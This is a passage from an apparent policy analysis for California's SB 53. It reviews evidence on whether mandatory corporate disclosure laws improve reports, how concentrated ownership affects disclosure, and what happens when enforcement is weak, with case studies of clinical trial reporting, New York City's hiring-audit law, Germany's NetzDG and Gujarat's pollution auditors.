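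The share prices offer some support. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share, tends to widen when dealers fear that other traders know more than they do. After the early starters began reporting, their spread fell by 0.135 in the study's units. The change for late starters was 0.146 higher, so their spread rose by 0.011. The researchers conclude that the late starters' reports made investors less equally informed, but that rise is too close to zero to support the conclusion. The evidence is stronger that the spread narrowed for companies that had chosen to report but not for those that had waited.

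The late starters also lost market value relative to the early ones, which suggests that they hadn't reported sooner because publishing was costly for them. But the companies chose when to start, and the researchers accept that they can't show cause and effect. Although a company that published its first report in 2016 is labelled "voluntary", it had known for two years that reporting would become compulsory, so some of the better reporting by early starters may itself be an effect of the law.

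### Whether the reports improve

Studies that assess the reports themselves have found mixed results. In *The effect of mandatory regulation on corporate social responsibility reporting quality*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2017) examined 1,830 separate CSR reports that listed Chinese companies published between 2009 and 2012. They concluded that compulsory reporting improved report quality overall. The improvement was greater for companies that were larger or had better financial results, and smaller for government-controlled ones.

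China's duty dates from 2008 and covered only some listed companies. Every report in the sample came after the rule, so the study could compare compelled companies with volunteers but could not compare either group with its own earlier reports. Volunteers are a demanding comparison group because they presumably expected to gain from reporting. But the companies that the authorities chose to cover may have differed from the rest in ways that would have led to better reports even without the rule. The study assessed the content of the reports but did not test whether the better ones were more truthful.

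*A Systematic Review of the Effects of Mandatory Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (Papafloratos and Pantazi, 2025) covers 171 journal articles published since 2015. Of these, 79 deal with the reports themselves, mostly their quantity and quality and less often their credibility. Several articles on the European directive found gains in both quantity and quality, but most expressed doubt that quality had improved. Four studies of individual European countries also found that companies published more information without clearly improving its quality.

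Some of the articles suggest why. Companies under the directive tended to avoid environmental information that was unfavourable or unavailable. They also reported fewer indicators than before, because they disclosed only those they considered relevant to the directive. A company that had once chosen its indicators to satisfy its critics could now choose them to meet legal requirements, which might be less demanding.

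Results from outside Europe were more favourable. Studies of Indonesia and Malaysia generally found increases in both quantity and quality, and Bangladesh's rules made reports more extensive. In India, the limited evidence showed that quality remained low and uneven. Some Chinese studies, including one by Wang and colleagues, found an improvement, while others found that quality was still low after the rule. Both can be true, since a report can improve and still be poor. Papafloratos and Pantazi suggest that clearer oversight may explain the better results outside Europe, but warn that many countries have been studied very little.

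Their tally should be treated with caution because they concentrated on the articles' abstracts and findings and did not evaluate the methods. A before-and-after comparison in one country therefore counts as much as a study with a matched control group. A majority of doubtful articles is weaker evidence than one well-designed study with a clear result. The articles' findings also differ from Ioannou and Serafeim's on one point, as the European directive did not lead more companies to adopt recognised standards. It did influence their decisions to seek outside assurance.

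The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act, one of the laws in the review, is clearly relevant to SB 53. It requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. Companies complied at a high rate, but the study in the review described their compliance as symbolic rather than substantive. Checking only whether each company had posted a statement would therefore have made the law look successful.

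Boilerplate is also common where companies have more freedom over what to report. According to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain research, about half of the companies registered with the American securities regulator use fairly generic sustainability text in their filings. In 2017 only 184 of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed their total greenhouse gas emissions, and 129 disclosed what percentage of their employees belonged to ethnic minorities. The United States had no general duty to publish sustainability reports, so a legal duty cannot be the only cause of boilerplate. A duty may still add to it by drawing in companies that would otherwise have published nothing.

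All of these studies examine what companies wrote, and very few researchers have compared reports with what happened. Olivier Boiral did so in *Sustainability Reports as Simulacra?* (2013). He took 23 reports by energy and mining companies and searched other sources for significant negative events involving the same companies. The reports omitted 90 percent of those events. This comparison tests accuracy because a report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

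The companies in Boiral's study reported voluntarily, so his result can't show what happens under a legal duty. A law against misleading omissions might have made them more forthcoming. But all 23 reports had an A or A+ from the GRI, its highest grades for how fully a report applied its guidelines, with the plus sign indicating outside assurance. Ioannou and Serafeim found that the use of guidelines and assurance increased after reporting became compulsory, and Krueger and colleagues measured quality by adherence to GRI guidelines. Boiral's companies did well on both guidelines and assurance but still omitted most of their bad news.

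### Why a higher score can mean less information

Researchers often score disclosure with a checklist of topics, giving a report points for each topic it covers. This lets them compare thousands of reports, but a report's score can rise while the report becomes less useful.

Suppose a mining company's voluntary report covers 20 of 50 topics, with specific figures on each, including the number of injuries at every mine. At one point per topic, it scores 40 percent. A new law then requires a statement on all 50 topics. The company's next report covers 45 of them in general terms and replaces the injury figures with a sentence about monitoring safety at all sites. Its score rises to 90 percent, but readers can no longer tell which mine had the most injuries.

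A finer scale is not enough to show the loss. If a general statement earns one point and a specific figure earns two, the first report scores 40 out of 100 and the second scores 45. The researcher would have to give more weight to the most important topics, and different researchers would choose different weights.

Frameworks written under SB 53 would be easy to score by counting how many of the law's ten subjects they cover, but a framework with one vague sentence on each subject would get full marks.

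A statement is informative only if companies with good results are more likely to make it than companies with bad results. Suppose half of all mining companies are safe, and that before the law 70 percent of the safe ones and 30 percent of the unsafe ones publish a safety report. A reader who knows these proportions and sees that a company has published can work out the chance that it is safe:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

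Suppose half of all mining companies publish safety reports voluntarily, and a reader who knows nothing else about a company puts the chance that it is safe at 50 percent. Seeing a report raises that estimate to 70 percent, and finding none lowers it to 30 percent. If a law then makes every company publish, the number of reports doubles, and the law would look like a large success in a study that counted reports. But if every report uses the same generic wording, the reader is back at 50 percent for every company and knows less than before the law. Readers gain only if the reports differ in ways that separate safe companies from unsafe ones, as they would if the law required an injury count for each mine and someone checked it.

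## Does concentrated ownership weaken the effect?

The averages in these studies combine companies with very different owners. Some have thousands of small shareholders, none of whom can tell the managers what to do. Others have concentrated ownership, meaning one or a few owners hold enough votes to choose the board. Much of the pressure to publish comes from outside investors, and an owner who controls the company depends on them less. A disclosure law might therefore have less effect on companies with concentrated ownership.

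### What a controlling owner gains and loses

Shareholders with small stakes can't monitor managers directly, so managers publish information partly to reassure them. A controlling owner can simply ask the chief executive for the injury figures. Fortuna, Ciaburri and colleagues (2020), in *CSR reporting and ownership structure*, therefore expected family and state companies to disclose less than companies with dispersed ownership. An owner with a 60 percent stake also bears 60 percent of a report's cost and may learn nothing new from it.

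Some owners also want to withhold information from outsiders. Arduino, Buchetti and Harasheh (2024) argue in *The veil of secrecy* that families that own companies value privacy and control for their own sake, and that a detailed report invites scrutiny that could threaten both. An owner who takes advantage of the other shareholders has an even stronger reason to disclose little.

But a family that owns a company may have its name on the product and hope to pass the company on to its children. A scandal would hurt such a family more than an investor who can sell the shares the next morning. Fortuna and colleagues describe research in which these families work harder for the goodwill of employees, customers and neighbours, and publicise what they do. Teng, Saidin and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Effect of Ownership Structure on ESG Disclosure in China* that large shareholders may also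 stop managers from neglecting distant risks to meet this year's targets. A state owner may want reports because it answers to the public, or because politicians want to see progress on a favourite project.

Studies of voluntary behaviour disagree about the influence of concentrated ownership. *The effect of ownership concentration on non-financial information mandatory disclosure* (Fiandrino, Rizzato and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2018 review of work on ownership and social responsibility. In that review, seven studies found that concentrated ownership went with less responsibility, four found that it went with more, and two found no clear relationship.

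### Disclosing less and responding less

Closely held companies may disclose less than others (a lower level), and a law may have less effect on how much they disclose (a smaller response). Either can be true without the other.

Suppose that after a law takes effect, the average disclosure score rises from 60 to 75 at widely held companies and from 40 to 65 at closely held ones. Closely held companies still score 10 points lower, but the gap has halved because their scores rose by 25 points and the others' by 15. A researcher who read only the later reports would see the remaining gap and might conclude that the law had failed with closely held companies.

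The two increases, 25 points for closely held companies and 15 for widely held ones, don't measure the law's effect either, because scores may have been rising anyway. If closely held companies outside the law gained 12 points over the same years and widely held ones gained 2, the law added 13 points for each group (25 − 12 and 15 − 2). A researcher therefore needs scores for both kinds of company, inside and outside the law, from before and after it took effect.

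The earlier model of disclosure shows that the response depends on why an owner prefers silence. There, publishing cost 20 points, companies that scored below 40 stayed silent, and an expected penalty of 5 points lowered that cut-off to 30. Now suppose that publishing costs a controlling owner 30 points because the owner values privacy. Or suppose that it costs the usual 20, but the owner doesn't plan to sell any shares and so gives readers' opinions only half the usual weight. With w as that weight, c as the cost of publishing and p as the expected penalty, a company at the cut-off score T does equally well either way when:

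wT − c = wT/2 − p

T = 2(c − p)/w

| Owner | Silent below, no penalty | Silent below, 5-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed shareholders (c = 20, w = 1) | 40 | 30 |
| Owner who values privacy (c = 30, w = 1) | 60 | 50 |
| Owner who cares less about readers (c = 20, w = 0.5) | 80 | 60 |

Both controlling owners disclose less than dispersed shareholders do. But the penalty raises disclosure by 10 points under the private owner, the same as under dispersed shareholders, and by 20 points under the owner who cares less about readers. Readers' opinions give that owner so little reason to publish that companies across a wide range of scores are close to indifferent, so a small fine is enough to make them publish. The example assumes that readers know which kind of owner a company has and that every company faces the same expected penalty. A powerful family or a state company that can avoid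 fines would respond less.

### Italy: closely held companies disclose somewhat less

Much of the evidence on levels comes from Italy, where concentrated ownership is normal. CONSOB, the country's stock market regulator, reported in its *2019 Report on corporate governance of Italian listed companies* that the largest shareholder held an average of 48.3 percent of a listed company. Only 13 listed companies were widely held.

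Fortuna and colleagues studied what 192 listed non-financial companies reported in 2014, before the European directive made reporting compulsory. Families controlled 131 of the companies, the state controlled 19, and 42 had dispersed ownership. The researchers recorded whether each company mentioned each of nine topics, such as employees or the environment, at all. Compared with companies with dispersed ownership, family companies were less likely to mention three of the topics, and state companies were less likely to mention seven.

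These results are fragile because nearly every company mentioned nearly every topic. Only about five of the 192 left out values and general interests, one of the three topics that family companies were less likely to mention. For all three topics, the estimates imply that family control divides the odds of a mention by more than two million. Estimates this extreme usually appear when every company in the comparison group mentioned the topic, in which case the statistical method cannot produce a finite estimate. Fortuna and colleagues also excluded 75 companies that had published no document on social responsibility, so they could not compare how often companies with different types of owners published none.

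Most of the documents in the sample weren't reports in the usual sense either. Of the 210 documents, 166 were codes of ethics, which set out principles and need not contain any results. The 19 state companies published 18 sustainability or integrated reports, while the 42 widely held companies published only 7. By that count the state companies disclosed far more, although Fortuna and colleagues conclude that the state companies disclosed less.

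Fiandrino and colleagues studied 2017, the first year in which reporting was compulsory. They checked the statements of 141 listed companies against 34 items based on the Italian law and found that the average company covered 83 percent of the items that applied to it. They measured concentration as the combined stake of each company's three largest shareholders, which averaged 54 percent. Companies with more concentrated ownership covered fewer items, but the coefficient (−0.191) was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent.

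The relationship is probably also weaker than they suggest. They interpret the coefficient to mean that one more percentage point of concentration lowers the score by 0.191 percent. But their table labels the coefficients "Beta", the usual name for coefficients in standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies differ. The other numbers make sense only on that reading. Otherwise, a company in its tenth year of reporting would score 167 points more than a newcomer on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation was 9.08 points for the disclosure score and 20.66 points for concentration, so the effect of one more percentage point of concentration is:

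−0.191 × 9.08 / 20.66 = −0.084 points

A company whose three largest shareholders held 80 percent of its shares would therefore score about 4 points lower than one whose top three held 30 percent. One item is worth about 3 points, so the gap is equivalent to between one and two items.

Italy also has a comply-or-explain corporate governance code. Alvino, Lepore and colleagues (2019), in *The moderating role of family ownership*, examined what 227 non-financial listed companies disclosed about their boards under this code. Companies with more concentrated ownership disclosed less, and the relationship was stronger where a family was dominant. This makes sense, because an owner who has chosen the directors gains little from explaining the choice to people who can't change it. Disclosure about boards may therefore be a poor guide to disclosure on other subjects, where the owner has less to hide.

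Arduino and colleagues followed Italian companies from 2016 to 2020, with 409 yearly observations. They counted a company as a family firm if the founder or a relative held at least 5 percent and the family was the largest or second-largest shareholder. They measured disclosure with a Bloomberg score that runs up to 100 and averaged 50 in their sample. Family firms scored 8.40 points lower than other firms in the same year and industry. Adjusting also for size, profitability, debt and the make-up of the board reduced the gap to 3.86 points, which was significant only at the 10 percent level. Much of the original gap therefore reflects other differences, such as family firms tending to be smaller.

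The clearest gap was in social disclosure, which covers subjects such as the treatment of workers. Family firms scored 5.28 points lower there after the same adjustments, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps in environmental and governance disclosure were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An average score can therefore hide the subject that a controlling owner is most reluctant to report on.

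The gap in social disclosure was smaller where institutional investors, such as pension funds, held large stakes. Arduino and colleagues estimate that the two largest institutions would together need about 14 percent of a family firm's shares to close the gap. In at least half of the observations, these institutions had no recorded stake. Arduino and colleagues did not test whether institutions led family firms to disclose more or bought shares in family firms that already did.

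These Italian findings are all correlations between ownership and the level of disclosure. Arduino and colleagues had data from a year before the duty began, but they estimated one average disclosure gap for all five years and did not test whether it narrowed. Fiandrino and colleagues had data from only the first compulsory year. The Italian studies therefore give some support to the claim that closely held companies disclose less, but none to the claim that a legal duty has less effect on their disclosure.

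### China: the mandate often had more effect

Teng and colleagues found a similar relationship in 1,008 Chinese companies between 2017 and 2022. After they adjusted for size, state ownership and other characteristics, companies whose biggest shareholder held a larger stake had lower Bloomberg scores. Before those adjustments, however, companies with more concentrated ownership disclosed more. The result therefore depends on the adjustments, which can't cover everything that makes closely held companies different.

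They also found more disclosure where other large shareholders could act as a counterweight, measured as the combined stake of the second- to tenth-largest shareholders divided by the stake of the largest. A larger top stake automatically lowers this ratio, so the finding is partly the same result measured another way. Still, it fits with *The myth of the "good governance code"* (Lepore, Pisano and colleagues, 2018), which studied comply-or-explain statements in Italy and also found that counterweight shareholders mattered.

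China provides better evidence on the response, because researchers can compare companies covered by its 2008 rule with those outside it, before and after it took effect. Chen, Hung and Wang found that profits fell on average at companies required to report (*The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities*). Huang's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Exploring Mandatory Sustainability Reporting in China*, found that the fall was larger where ownership was more concentrated, and also at companies that few stock analysts followed and at those with an auditor outside the four biggest accounting firms.

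Outsiders probably knew little about all these companies, so a duty to report may have demanded more of them. The companies may have had to collect data for the first time, or been embarrassed into spending on problems they had ignored. But a fall in profit doesn't show that their reports were good, because a controlling owner can spend heavily on a report that tells readers very little. Huang found that compliance costs rose under the rule, but that the reports tended to be ceremonial rather than substantive.

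In *Mandatory CSR disclosure, institutional ownership and firm value*, Shah, Akbar and Zhu used matching and difference-in-differences to study the value of companies between 2003 and 2020. The rule was associated with a fall in value, but the fall was smaller where institutional investors held more of the company. These investors may already have obtained much of the information, or persuaded the company to make the necessary changes. High institutional ownership isn't the exact opposite of concentrated ownership, though, because a company can have both a dominant family and large institutional shareholders.

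Liu and Tian (2021), in *Mandatory CSR disclosure, monitoring and investment efficiency*, tested whether the Chinese rule changed how well companies invested, with particular attention to companies whose controlling owner has a larger share of the votes than of the profits. For example, if a family owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of a listed manufacturer, the family controls half the manufacturer's votes but is entitled to only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of its profits. If the manufacturer wastes $100 million on a factory that mainly benefits another of the family's businesses, the family bears $30 million of the loss and other investors bear $70 million. An owner can gain more at other investors' expense when the gap between its votes and its profits is wider.

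Companies under the rule invested more efficiently afterwards, mainly because they cut back on excessive investment. The improvement was greater in companies that were state-owned, had smaller institutional holdings, or had a controlling owner whose share of the votes exceeded its ownership stake. Liu and Tian argue that the reports made these companies easier to monitor. They also found that the companies had not cut investment simply because social spending had used up the money.

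This is the strongest evidence against the idea that concentrated ownership weakens a mandate, since the rule had more effect in the companies where outsiders had most reason to distrust the owner. But Liu and Tian measured investment and only inferred that fuller reports improved monitoring. The rule also dates from the 2008 financial crisis, when the Chinese government began a huge stimulus programme that relied heavily on state companies. If that programme treated companies under the rule differently from the others, the stimulus could explain some of the apparent effect.

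The results for China consistently show that the rule had more effect on companies with weaker outside scrutiny, but they concern profits, market value and investment, not the reports themselves. The closest evidence on reports comes from Wang and colleagues, who found a smaller improvement in government-controlled companies, but they had no reports from before the rule. It is still unknown whether a mandate improves the reports of closely held companies less than those of other companies.

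### Founders, families, states and parent companies

Controlling owners differ in their reasons to disclose, but researchers often treat them alike. Both Arduino et al. and Fortuna et al. count founders as family owners, so their results can't distinguish a founder who still runs the company from heirs who only collect dividends. This is a serious gap for AI, where founders still control some developers.

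The effect of concentrated ownership may depend on whether the founder or a later generation controls the company. Fiandrino and colleagues cite a study of small and medium-sized firms in which family companies were more active in social responsibility from the second generation onwards than under the first. Heirs may care more about the family's standing, while a founder may still be focused on growth. But the study looked at what these firms did voluntarily, so it is weak evidence of what a large founder-led company would publish under a legal duty.

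State owners can make companies respond to a mandate without making their reports more useful to the public. Jiang and Kang found that companies catered to politicians' priorities to obtain preferential treatment. They warn that when a rule requires disclosure only on selected subjects, companies may concentrate on the most visible ones and neglect problems that take longer to appear. A state company has an especially direct reason to do this because politicians may appoint its managers. It might report at length on a poverty programme that the government wants to celebrate and say little about pollution.

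A company controlled by a parent may not publish its own report. Fiandrino and colleagues excluded from their study five listed Italian subsidiaries that had not published their own statements because their parents had already provided one. Group reporting avoids duplication, but a reader who wants to know about one subsidiary may find only totals for the whole group.

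## What happens when a reporting duty is weakly enforced?

Any firm, including one with a controlling owner, can ignore a disclosure law more easily if nobody enforces it. Enforcement can fail in four ways. Nobody may check whether firms have published what the law requires, or whether what they published is true. The duty may be so vague that firms can decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The maximum penalty may be too small to matter, or the authority may never impose a penalty.

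Weaknesses in detection, proof and enforcement compound one another, because a firm pays a fine only if somebody notices the breach, the authority can prove it, and the authority then acts. If the chances of those steps are one in two, one in two and one in ten, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 million = $25,000. Doubling the fine raises that to $50,000, while acting on every proven breach raises it to $250,000 and never acting reduces it to zero, whatever the size of the fine.

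Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the distance between what a law requires companies to disclose and the means of ensuring those disclosures are accurate. They suggest that checks on disclosures about AI training data may have to start with complaints from data workers or suppliers who know that a company's statement is wrong.

### Clinical trials: large fines that the regulator does not impose

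For decades, researchers left the results of many clinical trials unpublished. If the unpublished trials are mostly failures, doctors will think a drug works better than it does. In 2007 the US Congress made reporting compulsory for most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase. The sponsor (the company, university or agency in charge of the trial) must post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of the last participant's final measurement for the main outcome.

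The law requiring sponsors to report clinical trial results was vague at first, and people disagreed for a decade about which trials it covered. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 resolved this by setting out criteria that outsiders can apply to the register's data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, can fine a sponsor about $12,000 a day for each trial with overdue results.

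Results from the first trials under the new regulation were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, judged compliance poor and not improving. They downloaded the whole register of 316,342 trials on September 16, 2019, and identified 4,209 whose results were due. They left out doubtful cases to avoid wrongly accusing sponsors, and excluded trials with official permission to report later.

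| Results in September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Posted within a year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Posted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not posted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

By then the duty was clear, and anyone with some programming skill could spot a breach. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines, or about $1.6 million for each of the 2,487 trials that missed the deadline. The amount per trial is more than California can fine an AI developer for one violation of SB 53. But they found no fines and no public record of any other enforcement action under the 2017 regulation. This case best fits the weakness, among the four, of a penalty that the authority never uses.

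The study had no comparison group of sponsors who faced a real threat of fines, so it can't show how much enforcement would have helped. Some sponsors may have missed the deadline because they were disorganised. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest, and about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside the US government. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4 percent.

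Sponsors did eventually post results for 63.8 percent of the trials even though none had been fined, so the unenforced duty may have had some effect. Earlier studies found lower rates, such as 38.3 percent in a 2015 study. But those studies came before the regulation and included trials that the law didn't cover, so the difference doesn't show how much reporting improved.

A warning letter seems to be enough to get many sponsors to report. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) again put the share of trials that missed the deadline at about 60 percent. The researchers also obtained, through freedom of information requests, 58 preliminary warnings that FDA had sent between 2013 and April 2021, all but one about missing results. Sponsors took a median of three weeks to post results after a warning, according to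 CenterWatch, a trade publication on clinical research. That speed suggests that many of them already had the results and had not got round to posting them. FDA chose whom to warn, though, and other sponsors might have been slower.

FDA sent only 58 warnings in about eight years, or roughly seven a year. Ramachandran told RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, that the warnings came in waves. FDA sent one batch in 2013 and 2014 and did not pick up the pace again until 2020. Acceleron Pharma, the first company to receive a formal notice of noncompliance, finished its trial in June 2017. FDA warned it in July 2020, two years after the results were due, and sent the notice in April 2021.

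In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned FDA to send at least 250 warnings a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal notices. Sending 250 a year would have reached only about a sixth of the trials whose results were missing in 2019. FDA (2024) refused both requests. Its staff must read non-public documents to confirm that the law covers a particular trial, and its limited resources must also support other compliance programmes. To impose a fine, it must gather evidence and prepare witnesses, and the sponsor can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal twice. FDA did agree to make its preliminary warnings public, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* notes.

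The FDA also wrote that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few breaches, which is hard to reconcile with the independent counts. Inspectors may have mostly visited well-organised sponsors, or sponsors who expected a visit may have posted their results first. In either case, an authority that judged compliance by its inspections alone would have missed most of the non-compliance.

FDA has since become more active. On March 30, 2026, it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Gottfried (2026) points out in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* that these were reminders, not formal notices. According to FDA (2026), 29.6 percent of the trials that the law very likely covers still had no reported results. That is lower than the 36.2 percent in 2019, but FDA used its own method, and sponsors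 of the older trials have had several more years to report.

Nineteen years after Congress passed the law on reporting clinical trials, FDA still enforced it mainly by letter. In July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed eight formal notices and no fines. FDA sent two more notices in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

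It matters which results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable ones. DeVito and colleagues can't confirm this because they counted only whether results were on the register. They found that companies were more likely than other sponsors to report by the deadline, but that companies' overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. This could mean that companies post most results promptly and hold back a few on purpose, or that they abandoned some products and nobody was left to do the paperwork.

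### New York City: employers decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

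The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. If it selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24/30 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very low one and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break other laws against discrimination.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. They found 13 notices to applicants and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit.

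Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the 5 percent figure can't be read as a compliance rate. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters look at the score and then at the CV can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. When an employer has posted no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it uses no such tool, uses one it considers exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

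An employer with a bad audit can exploit this uncertainty by deciding that its recruiters will now treat the score as one factor among several, and then publishing nothing. Its silence is then ambiguous in the way Ronald Dye's model describes.

The city did little to find out who was covered. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two in about two years. Few complaints were likely, since applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters were misdirected. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

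The fines are low, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts separately. A year of illegal use could therefore cost more than $500,000, enough to hurt a small employer but not a large bank. The city has hardly tested whether fines of this size would work, because the duty is vague and compliance goes largely unchecked. SB 53 leaves companies less room to argue that they aren't covered, since coverage depends on computing operations and revenue. Still, a private company may be the only one that knows either number exactly.

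### Germany: Facebook counted the complaints from one form

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to deal quickly with complaints about illegal content such as incitement to hatred. They generally had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months on how many it received and how it handled them. Companies that broke these rules could be fined up to €50 million.

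The first full reports covered January to June 2018. YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000 complaints. Facebook, despite its very large German audience, reported 886 complaints about 1,704 pieces of content.

The gap came mostly from how each network collected complaints, not from how much illegal content it carried. Facebook users could click the ordinary button next to a post to report it as a breach of Facebook's own rules, or use a separate form to complain under the German law. The form was harder to reach, and Facebook's report counted only the complaints made through it. YouTube and Twitter had built the legal complaint into their ordinary reporting buttons. *Regulating Transparency?* (Wagner et al., 2020) compared Facebook's design with Twitter's and argued that such choices largely determined what the published numbers meant.

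In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for a report it considered incomplete. The office said the report left out a large share of the complaints about illegal content, and so gave the public a distorted picture of how many there were and how Facebook handled them. Facebook replied that its reports complied with the law and that the law was unclear.

Facebook's argument had some merit, because the act left room for dispute about what counted as a complaint. The €2 million fine was also small. Facebook's revenue in 2018 was about $56 billion, so it took in that much in a little over 20 minutes. But this authority checked the content of a report and imposed a penalty, which FDA had not done in more than a decade. It had a big advantage because three networks had reported on the same thing for the same months. A reader who saw only Facebook's report might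 have taken 886 complaints as good news, but the number looked implausibly low beside its rivals' figures.

### Do mandates have more effect where the rule of law is stronger?

The three cases come from rich countries with working courts, so a strong legal system doesn't guarantee that an authority will enforce a particular duty. But firms may take a new law more seriously in a country where the authorities usually enforce the law.

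In *Effect of mandatory sustainability disclosure announcements*, Li and Jia (2021) studied companies in 21 countries that announced compulsory sustainability reporting between 2006 and 2016. They included only companies that had published no sustainability information in the year before the announcement, and matched 158 of them with similar American companies, which had no general duty to report on sustainability. They compared how the two groups' environmental and social ratings changed from the year before the announcement to the year after. These ratings measure how well a company performs rather than how much it reports, although rating agencies rely partly on what companies publish about themselves.

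Ratings rose by about 10 points more, on a 100-point scale, for companies in countries that had announced a mandate. Li and Jia excluded companies whose duty had begun by the second measurement, so the gain came before the law took effect. It was larger in countries that scored higher on the World Bank's rule-of-law index, which rates things like the courts, the police and contract enforcement. Li and Jia attribute this to companies preparing for a mandate if they expect the state to enforce it.

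The direction of this result is plausible, but the estimated effect is implausibly large. Li and Jia estimate that one extra point on the index, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, adds 26.5 points to the effect of an announcement. A country half a point higher would therefore gain an extra 13 points, more than the average effect itself. Countries with strong courts also tend to be richer and to have a freer press, either of which could make companies respond more.

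The model also includes a separate adjustment for each country, which creates a technical problem. All the companies facing a mandate were outside the United States and all the comparison companies were inside it, so the country adjustments should already account for any average difference between the groups. If each country made only one announcement, they should also account for the rule of law, and it is then hard to see what the 26.5 measures. The finding is consistent with common sense and with the earlier evidence that investors responded more to strict government mandates than to lenient ones, but it adds little evidence.

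### Letters, public lists and inspections

The easiest fix is for the authority to write to firms that have not reported. The three-week response to FDA's warnings suggests that this works when a firm has been careless and the missing report is easy to identify. Such letters would have done little in New York City, where the authority didn't know which employers to write to.

Outsiders can also publish a list of offenders. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that names the sponsor of each overdue trial and shows how many days late it is. DeVito and colleagues, who built it, hoped that public tracking would help until regulators acted. But the share of trials reported on time stayed flat from July 2018 to September 2019, while tracking was under way. The share might have fallen without the website, but public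 embarrassment was not enough to raise it.

More inspections may not be enough either. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. Those factories complied only slightly more with pollution limits, probably because the extra visits were random and found fewer extreme polluters than visits the inspectors chose themselves. False reports deprive a regulator with few staff of the reliable information it needs to decide where to inspect.

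### The Gujarat experiment on auditors

The same four economists had already tested a way to make the reports themselves more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes their two-year experiment with the same regulator.

Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visited the factory, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. The regulator could close a factory that badly exceeded the limits, or have its water and electricity cut off. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer to a more lenient auditor. Fees were often too low to cover proper measurements.

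The experiment covered 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory had no choice;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit;
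- engineers from independent colleges went back to some of the factories to repeat the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, where auditors had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from a chimney. The engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had picked a convenient number instead of measuring. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of these auditors' readings wrongly put a factory within the limit.

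The new system made such false readings about 80 percent less likely, which would bring 29 percent down to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at factories randomly assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, since the same auditors behaved differently when a different party chose and paid for the audit.

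Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a factory from the middle of the range to being cleaner than about 58 percent of factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew their true emissions.

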